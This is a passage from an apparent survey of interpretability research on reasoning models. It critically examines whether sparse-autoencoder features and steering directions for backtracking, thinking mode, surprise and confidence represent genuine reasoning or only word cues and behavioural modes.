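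They describe the method as unsupervised, but only the training is. To find which features relate to reflection, they had GPT-5 label each step as reflection, backtracking or other, and noted the features most active on each kind. The directions for reflection lay close together, as did those for backtracking. The two groups overlapped considerably and were much better separated from the rest. This agrees with the high similarity between backtracking and uncertainty vectors in the 2025 study of labelled behaviours.

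For steering, Zhang and colleagues discarded features that were strongly active on more than one behaviour and averaged the remaining reflection directions into one vector w of length one. To suppress reflection, they removed the activation's component along it at the end of each step:

h_new = h − w(w · h)

Removing the component along w = (1, 0) turns the activation (0.5, 2) into (0, 2). Unlike subtracting a fixed-length vector, this never pushes the activation past zero along w. Removing the component made reflection rarer and strengthening it made reflection more common, on several tasks and also in Qwen3-8B. In one example, the model converts a point to polar coordinates correctly in every condition, but with reflection suppressed it checks its work less and writes a shorter solution.

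The directions in this experiment come from the last layer. If Zhang and colleagues also intervened at that layer's output, no further layers remain to carry the change to later tokens. The intervention can then affect only the next token, which is the first word of the next step, and the model continues its own text normally from there. The experiment would be good evidence that the opening word of a step can determine whether the model rechecks, but little evidence about an internal state of reconsidering.

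Zhang and colleagues also report a tight cluster of directions related to confidence, and say that steering with them makes responses sound more confident. This does not show that the directions track how likely the model is to be right.

### A feature for surprise in conversation

People also reconsider aloud in conversation. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning models work by imitating a discussion among several voices. If they are right, a sentence such as "Wait, that's not a word" could be one voice correcting another rather than a single thinker correcting itself.

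Kim and colleagues studied features from layer 15 of the distilled Llama-8B model, using an SAE trained on web text. They used a language model to estimate, from about 50 passages per feature, how often each of the 32,768 features was active in conversations between people. From the features that were mostly conversational and tended to be active near the start of a sentence, they chose feature 30939, which marks surprise or realisation, as in "Oh!". It was conversational in 65.7% of its sampled uses and is active on only 0.016% of tokens.

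The feature was tested on 1,024 Countdown problems, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and increased verification and backtracking. Weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

A control run by Kim and colleagues suggests that conversation explains only a small part of this gain, although they interpret it as a benefit of conversation. Strengthening a random conversational feature improved accuracy by about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, whereas strengthening feature 30939 improved it by almost 28 points. Something more specific to this feature must explain most of the gain. One possibility is that an expression of surprise usually introduces a new idea, and trying another combination helps in Countdown.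 In their statistical model of the results, the increase in verification and similar strategies accounts for only about a fifth of the feature's effect (0.066 out of 0.294).

The claim about several voices depends mostly on a language model's reading of the traces. The model identified more question-and-answer exchanges and changes of perspective in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in those of DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the same reasoning training, even after the researchers controlled for length. It also divided each trace into voices with different personalities, such as a sceptical, checking voice and a creative one. Kim and colleagues validated this method on 1,196 public debates, where it assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. All of those debates had at least two speakers, so the validation doesn't show how the method handles one person arguing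 with themselves on paper, which is the relevant comparison for a reasoning trace.

Strengthening feature 30939 also activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. This could mean that more voices take part, but one of the features that became more active responds to informal expressions of confusion or frustration, which a single chatty writer would also activate. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a model simulates several speakers directly or simulates one mind that holds an inner discussion.

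The result is relevant to self-attribution even if there are no separate voices. The feature is active when the model reads other people's surprise in web text, and strengthening it makes the model recheck its own work. This is fairly direct evidence that a representation can increase a model's backtracking without being specific to the model's own reconsidering. Nobody has yet compared the feature's activation on the model's own surprise and on a character's, so it could still respond more strongly to one of them.

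### What would count as a feature for reasoning

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, cites ReasonScore as direct evidence that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms. Ma and colleagues think that such conclusions need a much stricter test. By their definition, a genuine reasoning feature must meet three criteria:

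- **Reasoning specificity.** The feature is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation.** It is not active on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Semantic invariance.** It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different tone, vocabulary or style without changing its logic.

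Most earlier studies tested only whether a feature activates more on reasoning traces than on web text. A feature that just detects the word "wait" would easily pass this test, because the word is far more common in reasoning traces.

### Why sparsity may favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect cue detectors. They describe an activation from reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

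where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The second term stands for everything that varies between different ways of writing the same reasoning. The vector g is random and spread evenly over k − 1 further directions, and its average squared length is 1. All k directions are perpendicular and have length one.

They assume an ideal SAE, whose dictionary W contains exactly these directions. It chooses the feature activations z that minimise

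‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the absolute activations. Because the directions are perpendicular, we can solve for each activation separately. If x is the component of h along one direction, the best activation z minimises (x − z)² + λ|z|. For positive z, the slope is 2(z − x) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. The penalty therefore sets components between −λ/2 and λ/2 to zero and moves the rest towards zero by λ/2.

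The cue has a single component of size a, which shrinks only to a − λ/2. The varied part has k − 1 components with a typical size of b/√(k − 1), so the more directions it occupies, the smaller each component is and the more of them disappear. The theorem gives an upper limit on how much of its squared length the SAE keeps, on average:

kept ≤ b² × 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

Here φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at u, and u is the threshold λ/2 divided by the typical size of a component.

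If λ/b = 0.2 and the varied part occupies 100 directions, then u = 0.2 × 10/2 = 1 and the limit is 2 × 0.242/1, so at most about 48% of the varied part's squared length survives. With 400 directions, u = 2 and the limit is 2 × 0.054/2, or about 5%.

These limits are loose. The proof gives the exact share of squared length that the varied part keeps as 2[(1 + u²)(1 − Φ(u)) − uφ(u)], where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. This share is 15% for 100 directions and 1.2% for 400. A cue as large as the whole varied part (a = b) shrinks only from b to 0.9b, so it keeps 81% of its squared length.

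A second theorem covers SAEs that keep only the K largest components instead of using a penalty. If K stays fixed, the share of the varied part that they can represent also falls towards zero as the number of directions grows.

The size of the effect depends on the penalty. With λ/b = 0.02 and 100 directions, the exact expression gives 85% survival. Applying the theorem to a particular SAE would require estimating λ/b and the number of directions from real activations. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train in practice.

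A more basic limitation is that the theorem doesn't require v₁ to be a word. It explains why an SAE would favour a stable cue over a varied process, but that cue can be anything that stays the same across reasoning traces. If a model had an abstract signal for "this step is unreliable" and always represented it along the same direction, an SAE would keep it as easily as it keeps "wait".

If the objection holds, it applies to directions computed from labelled sentences as well as to SAE features. Since g averages to zero, the average of h is a v₁, so a difference of means would isolate the same cue without any penalty.

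Zhang and colleagues have a theorem that supports the opposite conclusion. They argue that an SAE recovers the true directions if each activation combines only a few directions, none with a very small coefficient and no two too similar. Ma and colleagues instead assume many small components. Both results can be correct because they make different assumptions about activations during reasoning. Neither theorem addresses the empirical question of which assumptions are closer to the truth.

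### Adding words to ordinary text

Ma and colleagues compared two sets of reasoning traces, one mathematical and one on general questions, with web text. They cut all texts into chunks of 64 tokens and took each feature's highest activation in each chunk. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the reasoning and web-text averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and kept the top 100 as candidates.

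Next, they found the words that most strongly activated each candidate feature and inserted a few of them into web text. For example, they might put three of these words at the start of a recipe, scatter them through it, or insert a short phrase. They classified each feature by the kind of insertion that had the strongest effect. They called a feature token-driven if its activation rose by a Cohen's d of at least 0.8, partially token-driven if the rise was at least 0.5, and weakly token-driven if it was at least 0.2. They called it context-dependent if the rise was smaller or wasn't statistically significant.

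In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidates were at least weakly token-driven. For one of the SAEs, which Galichin and colleagues had trained on the distilled Llama-8B model, the figure was 77% with the mathematical traces and 59% with the general ones.

Both figures include weak effects, and counting only large ones lowers them to 46% and 25%. Taking the strongest result from several kinds of insertion also raises the figures, since each feature has several chances to register an effect. The results still show that a few words are enough to activate a large share of the features that separate reasoning from other text.

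A feature activated by an inserted word may represent more than that word. "Wait" is normally good evidence that someone is about to reconsider, so the word might activate a model's representation of reconsidering even in a recipe. On Harding's and Millikan's accounts, a representation must be able to misfire, as a frog's fly detector does when it responds to small black pellets. Taken literally, the second criterion excludes any representation of reasoning that misleading words can trigger.

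### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then examined the context-dependent features, up to 20 for each combination and 248 in all. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the words and passages that activated a feature and asked it to propose what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning text that fit the proposed pattern, which counted as a false positive if the feature reached more than half of its highest activation on the reasoning samples. It also paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini could revise its attempts for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three false positives and three false negatives, and then gave a final verdict on the feature.

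Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given". Confidence was lowest for the SAE from Galichin and colleagues on mathematical traces, where it was high for 14 of the 20 verdicts.

The false negatives are stronger evidence than the false positives. A feature that represents reasoning might sometimes activate by mistake, but it is harder to explain why it would almost stop activating when only the wording changes.

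For features related to doubt and backtracking, though, the wording may be part of the behaviour. A paraphrase of "398. Wait, that's wrong, it's 408." could read "The product is 408, not 398." This keeps the arithmetic but removes the change of mind, so a backtracking feature should not activate on it. The third criterion would count that as a failure. It suits features for logical deduction better than features for reconsidering, and it could easily reject a feature for a real behavioural mode.

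The search may also reject features too easily. In Gemma-2-9B, inserted words had a small effect on average (a Cohen's d below 0.3, compared with 0.52 to 1.47 in the main combinations), yet none of the 40 features that Gemini examined in that model passed either. This could be because no SAE feature tracks reasoning, or because a language model with ten attempts can find three exceptions to almost any description of a feature. Running the same search on features for simpler concepts, such as French text, would help to separate these explanations. If those features also failed, the result of zero out of 248 would reflect the strictness of the test more than an absence of reasoning features.

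### The chunks, the ranking and the steering test

The short chunks make it hard to detect a signal about the reasoning. A model often backtracks because of a mistake it made hundreds of tokens earlier. If the model reads only 64 tokens from the middle of a trace, those tokens may not include the mistake, and a feature that tracks the reliability of the reasoning would have little to respond to. The chunk mostly preserves vocabulary and style.

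The ranking probably also misses features for backtracking, because it scores features by how well they separate reasoning traces from web text. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 in the 10% of reasoning chunks where the text backtracks, and 0 everywhere else. The averages differ by 0.1 and the pooled standard deviation is about 0.21, so Cohen's d is only 0.47, even though the feature detects backtracking perfectly. By the same calculation, a feature for mathematical language that is active in 30% of the chunks would score 0.93. The average among the 100 candidates for the distilled Llama model was 0.68 on mathematical traces, so the backtracking feature might not be selected. The candidates are therefore better described as features of reasoning text than as features of reflection.

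Ma and colleagues also strengthened three features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct and measured accuracy on AIME and GPQA. Their abstract describes the changes as minimal, but one feature lowered GPQA accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%, and the other two lowered it to 20.2% and 33.3%. Guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would give about 25%, so steering with the first feature probably damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer. These results do not contradict the gains that Galichin and colleagues found, because they come from a different model and only three features, which were also different. Ma and colleagues regard steering as an unreliable guide to what a feature represents.

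### How far the word-cue objection reaches

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by how active they are on reasoning text. They allow that a feature could respond both to a word and to some aspect of the reasoning, and that information about reasoning could be spread over many features. Suppose one feature responds to numbers that have appeared before, another to phrases such as "should be", and a third to results that are larger than expected. Each would fail the three criteria, but together they could still indicate that the model's result disagrees with an earlier one.

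The objection applies most directly to the ReasonScore features, because Ma and colleagues tested the same SAE. They selected candidates by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore, so they may not have examined many of the 46 features. But ReasonScore selects features that are active near particular words, so these features are more likely to be cues for those words, or at least for hesitant vocabulary. Galichin and colleagues' gains in accuracy don't rule this out, since a cue for "wait" could also improve accuracy by prompting the model to check its work.

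The objection has little bearing on the conversational feature, since Kim and colleagues already describe it as a marker of surprise. They claim that strengthening the feature changes how the model reasons, and a word can have that effect.

The objection has not been tested on the features that Troitskii and colleagues found before "wait". They chose those features for their effect on the output, whereas inserting words into text shows what a feature detects in the input. The earlier work on Gemma 2 suggests that the features that detect something in the input are often not the ones that affect the output. A feature that promotes "wait" without detecting any particular word would count as context-dependent in the insertion test, even though its effect could still be limited to producing particular words. A better test would be to ban "wait" and similar words while strengthening the features.

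Ma and colleagues also did not test directions computed as a difference of means. Ward and colleagues computed one from tokens before backtracking, so it is unlikely to respond to the word "Wait", but it could respond to something common in the sentence before. A reasonable test would be to insert sentences that typically precede backtracking into other text that contains no mistake. The small dictionaries that sort whole sentences into 5 to 15 categories are also untested.

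None of the three criteria tests whose reasoning a feature tracks, and a feature for self-attribution would probably fail them. The first criterion would count against such a feature for being inactive when the model reads about a student reconsidering. The third would also count against it if Gemini changed "I made an error" to "the student made an error" for style. The models in these experiments only read existing texts, so a feature that depends on the model's own reasoning might never have become active. The result of zero out of 248 is therefore evidence against single features that represent reasoning in general, but almost no evidence about whether any feature represents the model as the one who is reasoning.

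## Switching the thinking mode on and off

Backtracking and example testing are individual steps within a reasoning trace. Other studies compare a model that reasons at length with the same model answering immediately. If one direction accounts for much of that difference, it could increase backtracking just by switching on long reasoning, where backtracking is common.

### A dictionary for each mode

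In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied layer 13 of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-7B model, which normally writes its reasoning in a marked block before the solution. They turned thinking off by forcing the model to leave this block empty. They collected activations on mathematics problems in both modes (108 million tokens with thinking and 65 million without) and trained a separate SAE on each set. Each SAE has 65,536 features, with 20 active per token by the end of training.

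They ranked the features by total activation on easy, medium and hard competition problems. In thinking mode, feature 4416 ranked first at every level, with average activations of 75.2 on easy problems, 72.8 on medium and 73.9 on hard. The second-ranked feature, 8893, averaged about 53. Feature 4416 also produced 82 of the 100 strongest token activations on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. Without thinking, the leading feature produced only 37 of the top 100 on easy problems, but still all 100 on hard ones.

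Cheng and colleagues conclude that thinking relies on a few strongly active features regardless of difficulty, while direct answering spreads activity over more features. But they trained a separate SAE for each mode, so the comparison is indirect. Suppose both modes produced the activation (3, 4). An SAE with the feature direction (0.6, 0.8) needs one feature of strength 5 to represent it, while an SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two, of strengths 3 and 4. The same activation would therefore look more spread out in the second SAE. The two SAEs were also trained with different batch sizes, numbers of passes through the data and amounts of text. Running a single SAE on both modes would avoid the problem.

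The researchers call feature 4416 a "reasoning monitor" because it is strongly active in passages such as "Maybe this approach isn't working", but it is also strongly active in the middle of routine arithmetic. A monitor's activation should change with how well the reasoning is going. Reasoning presumably goes worse on harder problems, yet the feature's average activation hardly changed. This fits a behavioural mode better than a monitor, although an average can hide variation within a trace.

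### More "wait" from a suppressed feature

Cheng and colleagues then suppressed the three thinking-mode features with the highest total activation on easy problems. While the model was writing its reasoning, they multiplied a feature's activation by 1 − α, with α set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1, so α = 0.3 reduces an activation of 75 to 52.5. They report one set of results per feature but don't say which value of α produced it. In the table, the columns for doubt words and formulas give changes per 1,000 tokens.

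| Suppressed feature | Words such as "wait" and "let me" | Formulas | Answers still in the required box | Length | Different words per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.17 | −40.28 | 0% | +454% | −63% |
| 4416 | −19.38 | −35.22 | 10% | +410% | −37% |
| 8893 | −4.33 | −29.54 | 0% | +107% | −42% |

Suppressing feature 28634 made the model write "wait" more often and produce much longer traces, with almost no usable answers. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as compensation, in which a model that can't make progress keeps going by producing more expressions of doubt. But suppressing feature 4416 lengthened the traces almost as much while making those expressions rarer, so compensation would have to take quite different forms for the two features.

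A simpler possibility is that the model got stuck in a loop. The sentence "Wait, let me check." has about six tokens and contains two of the counted expressions. If repetitions of it filled a tenth of a trace, they would add about 33 counted expressions per 1,000 tokens, close to the observed increase. A looping model would also rarely get as far as boxing an answer.

The fall in different words per token is weaker evidence of repetition than it seems, because this ratio falls as any text gets longer. If we treat the averages as a single trace, the text became 5.54 times as long and the ratio fell to 37% of its earlier value, so the number of different words about doubled (5.54 × 0.37 ≈ 2.05). The missing answers are better evidence that the extra text achieved little.

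Cheng and colleagues did not suppress random features for comparison. The extra "wait" could be a reaction to any disturbance, since random noise also made the distilled Llama model write "Wait" more often. Choosing features by total activation does little to rule this out. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a recurrent network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and found that removing the network's most active SAE features changed its behaviour no more than removing random ones.

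None of the three features behaves like a switch that turns thinking on. Suppressing them made the traces 2 to 5.5 times as long, whereas suppressing such a switch should make the model answer more directly.

### One direction within one set of weights

Hybrid reasoning models allow a more direct comparison because users can turn thinking on or off in the same model. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B. They computed v, the difference between a model's mean layer 20 activations for tokens it wrote with thinking on and for tokens it wrote with thinking off.

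The researchers turned thinking off and added between 0.5 and 2 times the direction v at every token while the models worked on 120 competition problems. At the best strength, this closed roughly 70% of the accuracy gap between thinking off and thinking on in all three models. Typical reasoning expressions reached 89–97% of their density with thinking on. A direction computed from the solution that follows the thinking gave no comparable gain, so v does more than improve how the models present their answers.

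A second experiment tested whether models rely on the direction when they are not being steered. Developers sometimes train hybrid models further to make them more accurate with thinking off. Liu and Honavar did this with three training methods and found that the activations of the improved models had moved towards the thinking average. They then subtracted the amount of v that each model had gained. In nine improved models, this removed 42% to 79% of the gain in accuracy.

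In two other models, training had lowered accuracy and moved the activations away from the thinking average. For these models, the same correction added v instead of subtracting it, and accuracy rose. If the intervention had caused general damage, accuracy would have fallen in both groups. Changes of the same size along a random direction had almost no effect.

This is the best evidence in the literature that a single direction can control reasoning as a whole. The correction is no larger than the shift that training produced, so the usual concern about unnaturally strong steering doesn't apply. But v also affects style a good deal. For each point of accuracy gained, steering added 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reasoning expressions as training did.

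The direction may also adjust thinking by degrees rather than just turn it on or off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that released hybrid models still behave as if in a milder thinking mode when thinking is turned off. In Liu and Honavar's experiment, accuracy also rose gradually with steering strength.

### Starting to reason from a single feature

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, first released as *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought*, He and colleagues (2026) looked for features that start reasoning. They gave models the same school-level word problems with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one for the answer alone, and used SAEs to find features whose activation differed between the two. They studied six ordinary instruction-following models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and also tested the distilled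 Llama-8B reasoning model.

With the answer-only prompt, strengthening a single feature at the first generated token raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3%. Strengthening random features instead gave 26.1% on average. In Gemma-3-4B, strengthening ten features at the same token raised accuracy from 8.4% to 74.0%.

The steered models wrote out their reasoning, although the original title suggests reasoning that isn't written down. Llama's average answer grew from 17 tokens to 83, and Gemma's from 6 to 243. In the distilled reasoning model, steered answers averaged 651 tokens, nearly as many as the 694 with step-by-step prompting. Steering sometimes produced shorter reasoning than step-by-step prompting. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 60.0% with 141 tokens when steered and 61.1% with 421 tokens when prompted.

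One result in the study does show a gain without extra text, but the direction used was a difference of means. Adding it to Llama raised accuracy on a logical deduction task from 50.8% to 56%, while answers stayed three tokens long. The same method gave almost no improvement on this task in Qwen3-4B and none in Gemma-3-4B, so the result is weak evidence for silent reasoning.

He et al. describe Llama's feature as an indicator of the reasoning mode. It was more active with step-by-step prompting than with the answer-only prompt, but within each condition its activation was unrelated to whether the answer was correct (correlations of −0.02 and −0.06). One would expect this of a behavioural mode, not of a signal about the reasoning. However, even the correlation with the type of prompt was only 0.14. With step-by-step prompting, the feature's average peak activation was 0.10 (standard deviation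 0.41), so it was probably inactive in most of those answers. The feature can start the reasoning, but the model must usually start it in some other way.

The feature may also work by changing a single word. Steering changed the most likely first token from a number or dollar sign to "Let", and it lost most of its effect when the researchers applied it after the first token. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed that an opening word can greatly shorten a model's reasoning. They made two distilled Qwen models begin their reasoning with "To", a common opening in the models' shortest traces. The 7B model's traces became 5.4 times shorter on average, and the 32B model's 3.3 times shorter.

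He and colleagues have evidence against the simplest version of the word-cue objection. When they asked Llama to restate a problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without calculating anything, the feature was less active than with the answer-only prompt. But this test covers only what activates the feature, not how it affects the output. One could test the effect by writing "Let" as the first word without steering and seeing how much of the improvement remains.

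If most of it did remain, the word-cue and behavioural-mode readings would both be partly right, because the feature would promote a word that puts the model into a mode. Lin and colleagues also found a direction that works throughout the trace by contrasting the beginnings of short and long traces in four reasoning models. Steering towards slow thinking at every token made the models check their work and backtrack more often, so an opening word is not the only way to change modes.

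### Planning how long to reason

The length of a model's reasoning may be partly set before the reasoning begins. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations at the token that opens the thinking block. The probes predicted how many reasoning tokens the model would write, with correlations above 0.8 in several models.

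One way to get a direction is to take the average activation for each of the four harder levels of a mathematics benchmark, subtract the average for the easiest level, and average the four differences. Adding this vector, scaled by up to 0.2, made the reasoning longer, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter, while the final answer after the thinking block stayed about the same length. In the distilled Qwen-14B model, a suitable amount of steering raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 72.4% to 74.7%. *ThinkEdit* (2025) reports similar control over length in a Llama-based reasoning model.

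Sheng and colleagues found that adding the vector largely acts by making the token that ends the thinking block less likely, so the model keeps writing. This suggests that the vector could increase backtracking without any representation of doubt. If a model has reached an answer but doesn't end the block, it has to write something else, and reasoning traces usually continue by checking the answer.

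The number of tokens a model is about to write is a fact about that model, so a direction that tracked it would concern the model in Recanati's sense. But the vector comes from a contrast between easy and hard questions, and the probe may detect only difficulty, which is a property of the question. A better test would use two models that need very different amounts of reasoning for the same questions. If each model's probe predicted how many tokens that model would write, even among equally difficult questions, the activations would carry information about the particular model.

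### A mode without a thinker

The behavioural-mode reading treats the thinking direction as a setting that affects the model's whole computation but does not represent the model, much as switching a calculator to radians changes how it computes every sine without representing the calculator. This reading explains why length, checking, expressions of doubt and accuracy all change together in Liu and Honavar's experiments, and why the feature in Llama is unrelated to correctness. It also explains the first-person language, because the models learned this way of working from traces written in the voice of someone thinking aloud. Self-attribution would add nothing to the explanation.

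However, the results don't rule it out. Suppose activations had one entry for working step by step and another for "I am thinking about this". If the averages are (3, 1) with thinking and (1, 0) without, the direction is the difference, (2, 1). Steering would work equally well if only the first entry affected the reasoning, so we can't learn anything about the second entry from the fact that steering works.

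If a direction responds to statements about the model's own thinking even when thinking mode is off, that would be evidence that it isn't a pure mode. A researcher could turn thinking off and tell the model either that it reasoned at length about the previous question or that it answered at once, then make the same two statements about a student. Suppose the projections onto the direction are 0.7 and 0.2 for the statements about the model, and 0.3 and 0.2 for those about the student. Mentioning long reasoning then raises the projection by 0.5 for the model and 0.1 for the student. A pure mode doesn't represent anyone, so it gives no reason to expect that difference.

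The statements would have to describe thinking without asking for it, because a mode should respond to a request to think. He et al. found that prompts such as "Think carefully before answering" do activate their feature. The model would also have to keep answering directly afterwards, since otherwise the statement might have switched the mode on. If the direction were instead equally active for the model and the student, or for a long deliberation by a character in a story, the case for reading it as a mode would be considerably stronger. None of these studies made such a comparison.

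## Confidence directions that also control backtracking

When a thinking model reaches an answer in its trace, it can stop or keep checking. If it has an internal estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, it could use that estimate both to decide whether to keep checking and to report its confidence when asked. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues look for a direction that affects both behaviors. They derive it from the confidence ratings a model gives when prompted, whereas the 2025 uncertainty vector came from sentences that sound doubtful.

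### Asking for a rating in the middle of a trace

They studied three models with 32 billion parameters each: Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3, and the Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Each model wrote four traces for up to 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. Three benchmarks test mathematics (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA), and two contain multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

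A language model then searched the traces for answer proposals, which are sentences where the reasoning model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. "So the answer is 204" counts, but "Maybe the answer is 204" doesn't. On 60 traces the researchers labelled by hand, about 89% of the sentences it picked were real proposals. In 84–89% of traces, the reasoning model never proposes a different answer, so most later proposals only repeat the first.

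After a proposal, the researchers inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the model's probabilities for the ten digits. If the model gives probability 0.5 to 7 and 0.5 to 9, its rating is 8. The traces were already complete, so the inserted words could not affect them.

Two differences of means follow from this:

v_conf = mean(proposals with high ratings) − mean(proposals with low ratings)

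v_commit = mean(final proposals) − mean(earlier proposals)

The activations for v_conf come from the last token of the inserted question, and those for v_commit come from the last token of the proposal.

The researchers measured backtracking as the probability that the next token is one of seven words, such as "Wait", "But" or "Alternatively". One of these words follows 52–62% of the earlier proposals, depending on the model, and at most 2% of the final ones. The commitment direction compares these two groups, so it should be good at changing this probability, an advantage the confidence direction doesn't have.

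### One direction for two outputs

The researchers steered at a single token, at the end of the proposal when measuring backtracking and at the end of the inserted question when measuring the rating. The table gives the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting each direction.

| Model | Direction | Change in backtracking probability | Change in rating (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 0.585 | 4.717 |
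| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 0.556 | 1.080 |
| Qwen3 | Confidence | 0.645 | 4.286 |
| Qwen3 | Commitment | 0.641 | 1.222 |
| R1-distilled Qwen | Confidence | 0.744 | 6.089 |
| R1-distilled Qwen | Commitment | 0.814 | 0.563 |

In Olmo 3, adding the confidence direction lowered the probability of backtracking by 0.224 and subtracting it raised the probability by 0.361, which gives the 0.585 in the table. The commitment direction had about the same effect on backtracking but less than a quarter of the effect on the rating.

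Adding the confidence direction raised Olmo 3's ratings by 1.2 points on average, while subtracting it lowered them by 3.5. The increase was smaller partly because an answer that the model already rates 8 can gain only one point. Among the third of answers with the lowest initial ratings, adding the direction raised ratings by about 2.5 points.

The confidence and commitment directions are almost perpendicular. Around the layers where the confidence direction has the most effect on backtracking, their average cosine similarity is 0.028, and it never exceeds 0.122. Perpendicular directions can still have the same effect on one output. Suppose an activation is (x, y), the score for backtracking words is −(x + y), and the rating depends only on x. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) lowers the backtracking score by 1. Adding (1, 0) also raises the rating, as the confidence direction does, while adding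 (0, 1) leaves it unchanged, as the commitment direction does.

In Olmo 3, the logit lens suggests that the commitment direction is close to a word cue. It favours the first token of the tag that ends the thinking block, and its negative favours "However", "But" and "Therefore". The confidence direction instead favours "flawless" and "perfected", and its negative favours "questionable" and "controversial". None of these is a backtracking word, so the confidence direction must affect backtracking through later layers.

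Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the confidence direction might only encode the probability of a backtracking word, so they computed a direction directly from that probability. In Olmo 3, this direction changed backtracking by 0.786, more than either of the other directions did, but changed the rating by only 0.405. The second was that the confidence direction might encode how late in the trace a proposal comes, since ratings tend to rise as the model works. When they matched the two groups for position, the resulting direction kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking.

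Calling this "one direction" is slightly inaccurate, because the researchers computed a separate confidence vector from each benchmark and reported the best one for each test. Olmo 3's 0.585 change in backtracking comes from the AIME vector, and its 4.717 change in the confidence rating comes from the GPQA vector. The AIME vector changed the rating by 3.47, still far more than any commitment vector did. But the GPQA vector changed backtracking by only 0.237, although all five vectors point in similar directions (cosines of at least 0.85). The confidence rating and backtracking therefore seem to depend on overlapping but not identical parts of the activation.

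The steering was also very strong. At full strength, the added vector was as long as the average activation at that layer, as in the 2025 study of behaviour vectors, so the same caution about natural variation applies. General disruption of the model probably doesn't explain the results, because adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects.

### From the next word to the rest of the trace

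Lowering the probability of "Wait" does not necessarily make the model stop. To compare the effect of steering along the direction with that of changing the text, the researchers took earlier proposals after which the model had written a backtracking word. They either added a confident sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is 204" or left the text unchanged and steered at its last token.

In Olmo 3, steering at full strength cut the probability of a backtracking word by 48 points, while the added sentence cut it by only 3. But the added sentence was better at ending the thinking: it raised the share of traces that ended within 128 tokens by 16 points, compared with 10.5 for steering. The other two models showed the same pattern. When steering removes "Wait" from the next position, the model often continues thinking with some other word, so the large changes in the table overstate how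 much steering one token affects whether the model stops.

In the reverse test, the researchers tried to make models keep reasoning after their final answers. Replacing Qwen3's final proposal with a hedge such as "Perhaps the answer is 204" reduced the share of traces that soon ended by 16 percentage points, while subtracting the confidence direction reduced it by 28.

Steering at every token after a proposal had larger effects. The researchers chose steering strengths for each model that kept accuracy close to its unsteered level. After an earlier proposal, adding the confidence direction shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average and removed about four later proposals. Subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and almost five proposals. Accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.2 points. The usable range of strengths can be narrow. In Qwen3, doubling the subtraction strength lowered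 accuracy by 41 points.

The average change in accuracy is small because steering has two opposite effects. When Olmo 3 had proposed a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly elsewhere in the trace or in another attempt, it went on to the right answer in 16% of continuations without steering. This fell to 11% with added confidence and rose to 18% with reduced confidence. On questions where the model had sometimes ended up wrong, added confidence reduced how often it abandoned a correct proposal for a wrong final answer, from 7% of continuations to 4%. Added confidence therefore makes the model more likely to keep its current answer, whether right or wrong. This could happen because steering gives the model a false estimate of its reliability, or because it simply makes the model more decisive.

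Steering can shorten responses without first locating the proposals. Steering at a tenth of full strength from the first token shortened responses by 8–20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo 3's score on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because unwarranted confidence does most harm while the model is still choosing an approach. When steering began after 5,000 tokens, average accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points, but responses were only 3–10% shorter.

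### Whether models use the direction themselves

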